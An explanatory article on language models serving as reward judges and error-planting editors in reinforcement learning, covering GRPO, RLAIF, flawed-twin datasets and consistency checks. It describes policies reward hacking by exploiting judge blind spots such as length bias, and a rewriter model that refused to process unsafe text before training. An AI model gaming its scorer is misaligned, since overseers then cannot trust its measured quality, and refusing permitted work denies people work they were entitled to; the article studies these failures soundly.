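# Language models as judges for rewards in text-based reinforcement learning

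## The training loop and the human work it replaces

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A language model acts by writing, and most writing has no built-in score, so someone or something has to read the text and score it. At first, people did this and also wrote much of the material needed for it, including answers with deliberate mistakes. Language models now do much of both jobs.

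The language model being trained is called the policy. It works in a text environment, a task in which everything it observes and does is text, such as answering a question, holding a conversation, playing a text adventure game, or typing commands to software tools. In the simplest environments, an episode has one turn, in which the policy receives a prompt and writes one answer.

For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the policy's code against tests. This is called a verifiable reward. It takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but it requires a right answer to check against, and *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that an explanation or a recommendation rarely has just one. For those tasks, the reward can come from a judge, a language model that reads the policy's output and returns a score or verdict. An editor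 is a language model that rewrites a question or an answer in a controlled way, for example by planting an error or a contradiction, so that researchers have text with a known flaw.

### One pass through the loop

1. The environment supplies a prompt or, in a longer task, the transcript so far.
2. The policy writes several answers. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. The judge reads each answer and returns a score.
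4. The algorithm compares each score with the others in the group.
5. The algorithm changes the policy's weights, so that the words of better-than-average answers become more probable and the words of worse ones less so. Then the next prompt comes in.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one version of this loop, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average score as the yardstick. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage. If r is the list of scores for one prompt, answer i gets

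Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Every word of the answer receives this same number, so a sound argument with a botched last line loses on every word. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching: a clip on how much any one update can gain by changing a word's probability, and a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose a judge answers only yes (1) or no (0), and accepts 2 of 8 answers. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 1.5; dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.463. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted answer 0.75 / 0.463, about +1.62, and each rejected one about −0.54. (*DeepSeekMath* does not specify which standard deviation it uses. Dividing by 8 instead of 7 gives +1.73 and −0.58.)

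| Answers accepted, of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

A response gets the largest push when it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts. This is useful when the policy has at last solved a hard problem, but it also means that a wrong answer accepted by mistake, on a question the policy almost never gets right, receives +2.47. If all the scores are equal, as in the bottom row, the policy learns nothing from the group. *LLM-as-a-Coach* notes that this tends to happen near the top of a scale, where many satisfactory answers share the maximum score. A judge that adds a point to every score does no harm as long as the scale has room, since the point cancels when the formula subtracts the mean.

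The formula does not depend on where the scores come from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives it for a verifiable reward, which is 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else. A judge's yes or no can be used as the score instead.

### What people did, and what it cost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people, though at one remove. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. For each pair the fitting procedure minimises

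−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ turns the gap between the two numbers into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of one about 73%. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so even a perfect fit would inherit their disagreements.

Fitting a model to score the policy's answers avoids the expense of having the contractors score them. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass over that set needs some 9.2 million scores. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the price of one human preference sample at about $1.30, and at that rate the pass would cost around $12 million. Their figure is a rough estimate that counts only labour, calculated by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the number of samples. Their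 synthetic samples cost between one and two cents each, including writing the conversation and polling a judge 32 times on which answer was better.

Besides comparing answers, people have written the text with known faults that researchers need to train or test a fault-finding model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. They also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained a new critic against that reward model. Raters agreed with each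 other more on the altered programs than on untouched ones because they knew where the inserted bug was. Collecting the data took several months. When contractors had to review a program and write a critique from scratch, the median time was around fifty minutes.

Contradictions are shorter than programs but not obviously easier to write. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to continue existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. The workers wrote 17,713 such continuations. Each worker had to pass a five-dialogue test first and could write at most 20 examples, which implies at least 886 writers. Three other people checked a subset, and all three saw a contradiction in only 65% of those examples.

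In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024), three workers read each response for contradictions, and two had to agree. The researchers report that annotation cost so much more when the contradicted statement was further back that they took 3,250 dialogue contexts at the shortest distance, 1,000 at a distance of three messages and 100 at five. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT instead of human writers, on the ground that people struggle to invent good contradictions without repeating themselves. ChatGPT wrote 6,130 contradictory dialogues, and two people assessed a random sample of 200.

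| Human step | Recorded cost | What takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| Write a flawed or contradictory answer | At most 20 per writer in the dialogues of Nie and colleagues | The editor |
| Say what the flaw is | About fifty minutes per critique from scratch, in McAleese and colleagues | The editor, which can note the flaw as it plants it |
| Confirm that the flaw is real | Three extra readers per item | Partly a model; people still check samples |
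| Compare or score answers | About $1.30 per sample, in Banerjee and colleagues | The judge |
| Fit a reward model to the labels | A separate training run | Nothing, if the judge scores answers directly |

### From Constitutional AI to a judge inside the loop

Both jobs appear together in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. In the editing stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer. The researchers then instructed it to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They drew one of 16 principles at random each time and ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts. The operation is much the same as the one performed by the contractors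 of McAleese and colleagues, except that the assistant removed faults rather than inserting them.

In the judging stage, a model read two answers and a principle, and chose the less harmful answer. These choices, one per prompt, were combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. In the main version, the helpful assistant revised answers, and a separate model that had only gone through pretraining judged them. The method is sometimes described as one model revising and judging itself, but this is true only of a variant in which the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as more harmless than ones trained on human harm labels. With too much training, the assistants became preachy or attached stock reassurances to most of their replies, an early case of a policy learning to produce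 what its scorer rated highly.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human labels with AI labels under the same conditions, which Bai and colleagues had not done. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy.

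The same paper also removed the reward model. A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before training, and the policy's new answers look less and less like those as it changes. Lee and colleagues instead prompted an off-the-shelf language model to rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. On summarization, people preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained through a reward model with a labeler of the same size. This is the five-step loop above, with the language model as the judge in step 3.

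*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats RLAIF as a standard extension of RLHF in which an AI's probability of preferring one answer replaces a human's. It emphasizes how closely the two probabilities match and how any mismatch affects learning. According to *LLM-as-a-Coach*, training for open-ended tasks now often relies on a judge that applies a rubric, a written list of criteria.

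The case for using language models to save money is strong, at least for labeling. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal budgets on human and synthetic preference data, and synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. On helpfulness, human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of three base models; on summarization, it never did. However, they trained on fixed sets of pairs and had no judge score new answers during training, so the policy could not adapt to its scorer. A language model also did the final grading. The researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 50 examples per task and found that it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

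### Is judging really easier than writing?

A model must be able to judge answers better than it can write them for there to be much point in using it to train itself or a model of equal strength. Everyday experience favours this premise, since many readers can recognise a good ending to a mystery but could not have written one.

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, tried to measure the gap between a model's ability to write text and its ability to judge it. They asked FLAN-T5 models of three sizes to write sentences using given sets of concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and people marked the results. They then asked the same model a yes-or-no question about whether each sentence used the concepts correctly. The smallest model, with 780 million parameters, wrote 27% of its sentences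 correctly and judged 42% correctly. The figures were 39% and 54% at 3 billion parameters, and 60% and 66% at 11 billion.

Models of every size scored higher at judging sentences than at writing them, but the comparison favors judging because a yes-or-no question can be guessed, while writing a correct sentence by luck is nearly impossible. Since 73% of the smallest model's sentences were wrong, a judge that always said no would have scored 73%, far above the model's 42%. For the middle model, always saying no would have scored 61%, again above the model's actual score. Only the largest model beat a constant answer, by six points.

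The method can still work despite the judge's low overall accuracy, because the policy learns from the difference in average score between correct and wrong sentences. A judge that accepted every correct sentence and 79% of the wrong ones would be right about 42% of the time on the smallest model's output, but it would still score correct sentences higher on average.

Pang and colleagues used a copy of the 780-million-parameter model as the judge and kept its weights fixed while the policy learned. Average accuracy over twelve reasoning tasks rose from 31.23% to 37.09%. Going by the task results they report, training on the correct answers raised it to about 43.9%, so the self-judge produced a little under half of that gain. Its share was much smaller on some tasks. On a set of puzzles about who is lying, training on the correct answers raised accuracy from 43.6% to 72.2%, while training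 with the judge raised it to 52.9%. *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the main result. The later version adds gains of about 15% on grade-school mathematics and 14% on programming with more recent, though still small, models.

The premise looks weakest where checking an answer means solving the problem again. In *HRLAIF* (2024), GPT-3.5 picked the better answer to mathematics problems only 55.55% of the time, and a multi-stage labelling procedure raised this to 80.0%. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the first figure is out of date, but the same difficulty should return wherever the problems are hard for the judge.

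McAleese and colleagues observe that people can usually evaluate an answer faster and more easily than they can produce an ideal one, but they expect this to stop being enough as models surpass even seasoned experts. Their human reviewers, at fifty minutes per program, caught fewer of the planted bugs than the models did, partly because they wrote shorter reviews and did not always know the relevant software libraries.

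Pang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found that models struggle to improve themselves. They reply that those studies asked for detailed written feedback, which can be as hard to produce as the answer itself. That seems fair, but it limits their claim to cases where the model gives only a verdict.

A model that can recognise a good answer may still not score it reliably. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) addresses this gap by training the judge in parallel with the policy, using only a collection of reference answers. On integer multiplication and on writing arithmetic expressions as code, the policy's accuracy could match or exceed what exact rewards achieved. A frozen judge cannot adapt as the policy changes. It may assess the policy's first answers accurately and its later ones badly, because each update moves the policy towards whatever the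 judge scores highly, including faults it misses. When the score rises in this way but the quality does not, the policy is reward hacking.

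## Writing flawed answers with an editor model

An editor model can make data for testing or training a judge by introducing one flaw into a good answer. This produces a pair of nearly identical answers in which the original is known to be better. The method works because planting an error is usually easier than finding one. For example, an editor can change a date in a history essay without having the knowledge of history needed to notice the change.

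### Making the flawed twin

1. Choose a type of error.
2. Tell the editor to make one error of that type, leave everything else alone, and record the change.
3. Check that the edited answer is really wrong.
4. Check that the error is hard to spot.
5. Discard the answers that fail a check, or have the editor try again.

Suppose the question is why bread dough rises.

| Version | Answer | Recorded change |
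|---|---|---|
| Original | Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Because the dough traps the gas, it rises. | None |
| Swapped entity | Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off oxygen. Because the dough traps the gas, it rises. | Carbon dioxide became oxygen |
| Reversed cause | Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Because the dough rises, it traps the gas. | Cause and effect changed places |

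The swapped entity passes step 3, since yeast does not give off oxygen. It may also pass step 4, because the sentence still sounds like school biology. The reversed cause uses the same words as the original, so a judge has to follow the reasoning to catch it and cannot just look for an unlikely word. Changing "sugar" to "starch" would fail step 3. The answer would be imprecise but hardly wrong, since enzymes in flour turn starch into sugar for the yeast.

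Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used both of these edits and two others. One of the others, crucial omission, removes a detail that the answer needs. In their example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. The other, logic reversal, flips a comparison or a condition, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator. Gemini 3 Flash edited answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to 500 hard prompts, mostly in programming and mathematics, and 250 creative-writing prompts. With each edited answer, it returned a log of the change, a rating of how hard the error would be for a general reader to find, and three imitation user complaints of varying detail. Gemini fees for the whole project, including the later rewriting and judging, were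 about $2,000.

Flawed answers must stay labelled as flawed, because a model trained on them as good answers can learn the flaws. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, had a model write answers that kept the form an instruction asked for but contradicted its content. They then trained small models on these answers as if they were good ones. After training, about 70% of the small models' responses followed the flawed pattern, and accuracy fell to about 25%.

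### Training a judge on spoiled text

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, used an editor and a judge during pretraining, which is unusually early. In pretraining, a model normally learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of ordinary documents. Here the policy, a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, read the opening of a document and wrote the next 128 tokens, and the judge scored the result.

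To train the judge, the researchers told a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite real continuations so that they stayed close to the original but contained factual errors or unsafe content. Each pair of original and rewrite became two training examples, one in each order, so that the judge could not do well by always picking the first option. This gave 75,432 training examples from 37,716 pairs, plus 4,096 examples for validation. For the safety examples, the same model assessed existing, unedited passages eight times each, and the researchers kept only those on which all eight verdicts agreed: 3,192 for training and 512 for validation.

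The researchers then used GRPO to train a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, as a judge. The model wrote out its reasoning and a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. Judging was now a task with a verifiable reward, because the researchers knew the labels in advance.

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter judge did about as well as chance, picking the unspoiled continuation between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the kind of text. Even the 70-billion-parameter model, which had done the spoiling, picked it only 66% to 85% of the time. Tan and colleagues found that the untrained models went wrong mainly by favouring text that felt complete over text that fitted what came before. After 500 training steps, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored above 90% on both quality and safety.

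For quality, the judge compares every pair of candidate continuations, and each candidate's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With 16 attempts by the policy plus the original text, there are 17 candidates and 136 pairs, and a candidate that wins 12 of its 16 comparisons scores 0.75. For safety, the judge gives each candidate a separate verdict, which the researchers combine with the quality score. Comparing every candidate with a single fixed continuation instead requires fewer comparisons but worked less well, lowering the trained policy's win rate against the original model from 73.6% to 59.6% in the safety experiment.

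Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the scores to make the highest-scoring candidate more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. Unlike GRPO, DPO can learn from text that the policy did not write. The candidates can therefore include the original continuation and an improved version from a second editor, the rewriter, as well as the policy's attempts.

The rewriter, another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to copy safe continuations word for word and to replace unsafe ones with safe ones. Its reward was 1 for an exact copy of a safe passage. For an unsafe passage, the reward was the average of the judge's quality and safety verdicts on the replacement. Without this training, the rewriter refused to work on unsafe text. Early on, the policy wrote badly, and the judge mostly picked the originals and the rewrites. As the policy improved, the judge picked its own attempts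 more often.

| Aim | Judge supplying the reward | Win rate against the original model | Score on the aim itself | Average on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.3% | Coherence, 50.1 to 87.9 | 47.6 to 50.8 |
| Factuality | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0% | 42.3 to 57.6 | 47.6 to 50.5 |
| Safety | The trained 8-billion judge | 73.6% | 76.9 to 91.1 | 47.6 to 49.1 |

Only the safety result comes from the judge trained on spoiled text. The other two experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with written instructions and no further training. For factuality, it used the original continuation as a reference answer and gave a score of 1 if it found no invented content, 0.5 if it found possible invention and 0 if it found definite invention. In a direct comparison on quality, with eight attempts per document, the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter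 judge won 72.1% of the time and the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won 84.3%.

GPT-OSS-120B also decided those wins, using the same instructions as when it judged during training. The quality gains must therefore include some skill at scoring well with this judge, and the comparison between the two judges also favours GPT-OSS-120B. Scores on the standard benchmarks, which involve no judge, rose by only 1.5 to 3.2 points. The safety result is less exposed to this problem because different models supplied the rewards and graded the results.

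The rewriter mattered less than the design suggests. The main safety experiment used the original text and 16 attempts as candidates, and adding a rewrite lowered the safety score from 91.1 to 88.9. Rewrites helped more when the policy started from random weights. Training on them without a judge raised that policy's safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, and letting the judge choose between a rewrite and one attempt raised it slightly further, to 97.5. The judge mainly improved quality, raising the win rate against the original Llama model from 1.6% with rewrites alone to 32.4%.

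### Grading how hard an error is to spot

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test judges on subtle errors. They gathered questions on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, and had GPT-4o plant one error in each answer. The 2,092 flawed answers were split evenly among four kinds of error: inventing a fact, reversing a logical relation, overclaiming by dropping the hedges from a qualified statement, and leaving out an essential condition, such as which patients a drug is unsafe for.

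A separate call to GPT-4o graded each error for subtlety on a five-point scale, where 5 meant that only someone with expertise in the field would detect it. If the grade was below 4, the editor tried again, up to three times. After these retries, 431 answers were still graded below 4, and in 254 of them the error was an omission. The researchers flagged these answers but kept them. One researcher read all 431 and confirmed that each contained the intended error. Leaving out the flagged answers changed no judge's score on any type of error or presentation by more than 2.4 points.

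The subtlety grades barely predicted how hard the flaws were to catch. Across the seven judges, the rank correlation between an answer's grade and the judges' success was −0.115, where −1 would mean that higher grades always went with more mistakes. Li and colleagues also had a second editor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write flawed answers to 200 of the same questions. These answers received almost the same average grade as the first editor's (3.88 against 3.82), but the judges' scores on them were 17.8 points lower on average, and up to 40 points lower on invented facts. The ranking of the judges mostly held, so such a set can still show which judge is better, but a figure like "90% of errors caught" depends heavily on which model wrote the errors.

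McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used a more direct check, requiring contractors to insert bugs that a critic model missed at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. An automatic version would run the judge several times on each edited answer and keep the answers that the judge sometimes accepts.

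Selecting errors this way tailors the set to the judge used to select them. Li and colleagues had this problem with a hard subset of 245 questions that at least one of their judges had got wrong. To avoid it, they built another 139 hard pairs without looking at the judges' mistakes. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a minor flaw to each correct answer and one or two true statements to each wrong answer, leaving the wrong answer's main error in place. The best judge's accuracy was 76.3% on these pairs, compared with 97% on the full set, and the worst judge's was 51.1%, compared with 71%.

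### The same error, polished or padded

Li and colleagues also tested whether presentation could hide an error. GPT-4o polished each pair to sound more formal and authoritative, keeping the facts the same and the length within 20% of the original. It also made a padded version of each pair by roughly doubling the length of the flawed answer and leaving the correct one unchanged. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both the plain and altered versions.

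| Judge | Right on plain and polished | Right on plain and padded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% |

Polishing did little harm to the judges' accuracy, but padding greatly reduced it for some of them. GPT-4o must have been right on at least 90.3% of the plain pairs, so padding turned its correct verdict into a wrong one on at least 28% of all pairs, even though the error was still there. All seven judges are older than the current leading models, and they vary so widely that a newer judge needs its own test. In training, a judge with this weakness would reward the policy for length.

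### Edits that leave the answer correct

Sometimes the editor changes an answer without making it wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check 96 edited answers. Of the 64 answers to hard prompts, 92.2% were definitely wrong after the edit, compared with 59.4% of the 32 creative writing answers. The lower rate is unsurprising because a short story makes few claims that an edit could falsify. Changing the name of the hero's village, for example, does not make the story incorrect. The researchers left creative writing out of their main results.

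An edit that fails to make an answer worse does more damage in training a judge than in testing one. A test wrongly marks the judge down for accepting the answer, but training rewards it for rejecting a good answer, which it may keep doing when it scores the policy.

Filtering for subtle errors can make the problem worse, because an answer whose edit introduced no error is likely to pass the filter. Li and colleagues checked by hand the 431 answers with the most obvious errors, but harmless edits are more likely to be among the 1,661 that passed the filter. Harmless edits could also explain part of the drop in accuracy with the second editor. Regenerating answers until they pass carries a similar risk, because each new attempt is another chance for a bad answer to pass by mistake. Scaria and colleagues regenerated their answers until every one scored at least 4 out of 5 with a second model.

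For code, a program can do much of the checking by running the edited version against tests and discarding it if it still passes. For prose, a second model can use the editor's log to check whether the recorded change makes the answer false. This is easier than finding the error without the log, but people still need to check a sample from each subject.

### Clues other than the error

A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. In the data of Tan and colleagues, people wrote most of the original continuations and a Llama model wrote all the spoiled ones, so a judge could do well by telling human prose from machine prose. The endings may also have given the answer away, because the originals stopped after 128 tokens, which must often have been mid-sentence, while a model asked for a continuation may finish its last sentence. That would fit the untrained judges' bias toward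 text that felt complete, and training may have taught the judge to prefer text that breaks off. The judge probably learned something about quality too, since GPT-OSS-120B favored the text of the policy trained with this judge.

Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem. GPT-4o wrote both the full correct answer and the flawed one for their multiple-choice questions, which made up more than half of the set, so the two answers shared a style. But length may still have revealed some errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 97% of the invented facts but only 86% of the omissions, while GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the invented facts and 95% of the omissions.

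The weakest judge probably did best at catching missing conditions because it prefers long answers. Deleting a condition makes the flawed answer shorter, so a judge that likes long answers picks the correct one without noticing what is missing. Consistent with this, the judges that resisted padding best tended to rank lowest on omissions, with a rank correlation of −0.75, though with only seven judges this evidence is only suggestive.

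McAleese and colleagues looked for such clues by training classifiers to predict whether a program had been tampered with. Small classifiers struggled even when half of the programs had been tampered with, so the contractors had evidently left no simple giveaway. The same test would work for an editor model. If a small classifier can separate edited answers from originals without understanding the subject, the pairs contain a clue that the judge can also use. One remedy is to tell the editor to rewrite the correct answer too, changing only the wording, so that both answers have the editor's style.

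Even when a pair has no stray clues, judging it is easier than the judge's task in training, because the two answers differ in one place and comparing them reveals the error. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the original and edited answers together, it chose the original between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error.

They then had Gemini 3 Flash revise the edited answers, once with a hint about the error and once without. In 205 cases, the revision with the hint removed the error and the revision without it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of these cases and the uncorrected one in 39.0%, with the rest tied. The two revisions differed in many ways besides the error, and the one without the hint tended to have more stylistic improvements.

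These 205 cases are a hard sample because the revising model had failed to find the error itself. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B did the revising, the same judge chose the corrected answer in 80.8% of 574 such cases. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers to a prompt differ throughout, as the revisions did, so a near-perfect score on twins is a poor guide to how well the judge will do in training.

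### Errors the policy would not make

The errors an editor is told to make can differ from those a policy makes on its own. The bugs that contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT produced naturally, and harder for people to find. The critic trained mostly on inserted bugs learned to ignore types of error that were rare among them. Raters still preferred its critiques of natural bugs to human ones 63% of the time. Critics trained only on unmodified programs did worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert errors closer to those a model would make, which would also spare contractors the work of inserting them.

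Making artificial errors more like natural ones may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to notice and fix their own mistakes by training them on artificial ones. The researchers collected 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had made a calculation error. The training data's roughly 100,000 incorrect steps covered nearly all of these natural errors, often with high probability, but the models still did not learn to correct themselves. Judging someone else's answer is a different task from correcting one's own, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show that training can fail even when artificial errors match natural ones well.

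The policy's errors also change during training, and a set of edited answers made beforehand won't reflect those changes. OpenAI's researchers partly addressed this by twice replacing the critic that their contractors' new bugs had to get past. Other methods keep training a critic against the policy. For a frozen judge, the simplest precaution is to collect the policy's mistakes at several points in training, have people check them, and add them to the edited answers used for testing.

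## Scoring a model's contradictions with itself

Editing a good answer can produce one with a known flaw, but for many questions nobody has a good answer to edit. For example, no one knows yet whether a bill will pass next year. Researchers can still check a model's answers against each other. If a model gives the bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, at least one figure is wrong, whatever happens to the bill.

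### Questions whose answers must fit together

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. A model f passes a check if, for all questions x₁ to xₙ,

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

R is a relation among the questions, such as one being the negation of the other. S is the relation that the true answers must then have, such as adding up to 100%. The check requires people to be able to verify both relations, but not to know any of the true answers. If the model's answers violate S, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Passing the check proves much less, since wrong answers can also satisfy S.

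Suppose the starting question is whether it will rain in Oslo on Saturday.

| Relation | Related question | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Will Oslo have rain on Saturday? | Equal to the original |
| Negation | Will Oslo stay dry on Saturday? | The two add up to 1 |
| Implication | Will it rain in Oslo this weekend? | At least as high as the original |
| Conjunction | Will it be both rainy and windy in Oslo on Saturday? | No higher than rain alone or wind alone |
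| Condition | If it rains in Oslo on Saturday, will it be windy? | Multiplied by the chance of rain, gives the conjunction |

Even very strong systems fail such checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game when a position has no pawns and no castling. The engine scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On 200,000 of these positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching eight times as many continuations cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method that generated new positions from the worst failures found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

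### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A pass-or-fail reward would be too strict, because a model that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next has contradicted itself, but not by enough to matter much. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops two measures that increase smoothly with the size of the contradiction, and applies them to ten relations, including the five above.

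Language models produced most of the test material:

1. The researchers collected forecasting questions from prediction websites and had models write others from news articles.
2. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, including their detailed rules for what counts as a yes.
3. For relations that join two separate questions, a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other. The researchers kept the best 200 of 2,000 combinations for each relation. This weeded out pairings like SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
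4. Another model call rejected sets in which the intended relation did not hold, for instance because the fine print of the "negation" was not the exact opposite of the original.
5. The model under test answered each question in a separate call, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

Without step 4, the model could lose points for answering correctly.

One of the measures, which the researchers call frequentist, starts from an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often an event happens. Its figures would wobble by chance, more around 50% than near 0% or 100%. The measure divides the contradiction by the expected wobble. If P implies Q but the model gives P the higher probability, the violation is

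v = (F(P) − F(Q)) / √(F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(Q)(1 − F(Q)) + 0.001)

where F is the model's probability. The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. If F(P) is not higher than F(Q), the violation is zero.

Let P be rain on Saturday and Q rain at some point in the weekend, and suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to P and 0.4 to Q. The numerator is 0.2. Without the small constant, the denominator is √(0.24 + 0.24), or about 0.693, so the violation is about 0.29. Paleka and colleagues count anything above 0.129 as a contradiction, so the model clearly fails. If the probabilities were 0.21 for P and 0.01 for Q, the gap would still be 0.2, but the violation would be about 0.48 because the imaginary forecaster's estimates would vary less there.

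The other measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. In the betting scheme, a trader who moves a probability from a to b earns ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it does not. In the rain example, the trader's best move is to set both probabilities to 0.5. If it rains on Saturday, the trader earns ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.04. The trader earns the same if the weekend is dry, and about 0.45 if it rains only on Sunday. The guaranteed profit is therefore about 0.04, roughly four times the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues tolerate.

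They then tested whether more consistent models were also more accurate, using forecasters built on eight language models and questions whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Across all ten relations combined, the frequentist measure's correlation with the Brier score was 0.85 on questions from prediction websites and 0.66 on questions from news articles. Error rates on a standard knowledge test correlated less strongly with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations varied widely between relations. With the profit measure, they were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional check, but 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other for negation.

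None of these models had trained on the measures. When the researchers corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts became more consistent in that respect, but their accuracy and their performance on other checks did not reliably improve.

### Contradictions in a conversation

In dialogue, answers are rarely probabilities, so a judge has to decide whether two statements conflict. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge to train models that play people. These models can stand in for users when researchers train or test a chatbot, but they tend to drop their roles. A model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist.

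The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its verdict J is 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a speaker with T lines, r₁ to r_T, the researchers defined three scores.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona the model received at the start:

(1/T) Σₜ J(persona, rₜ)

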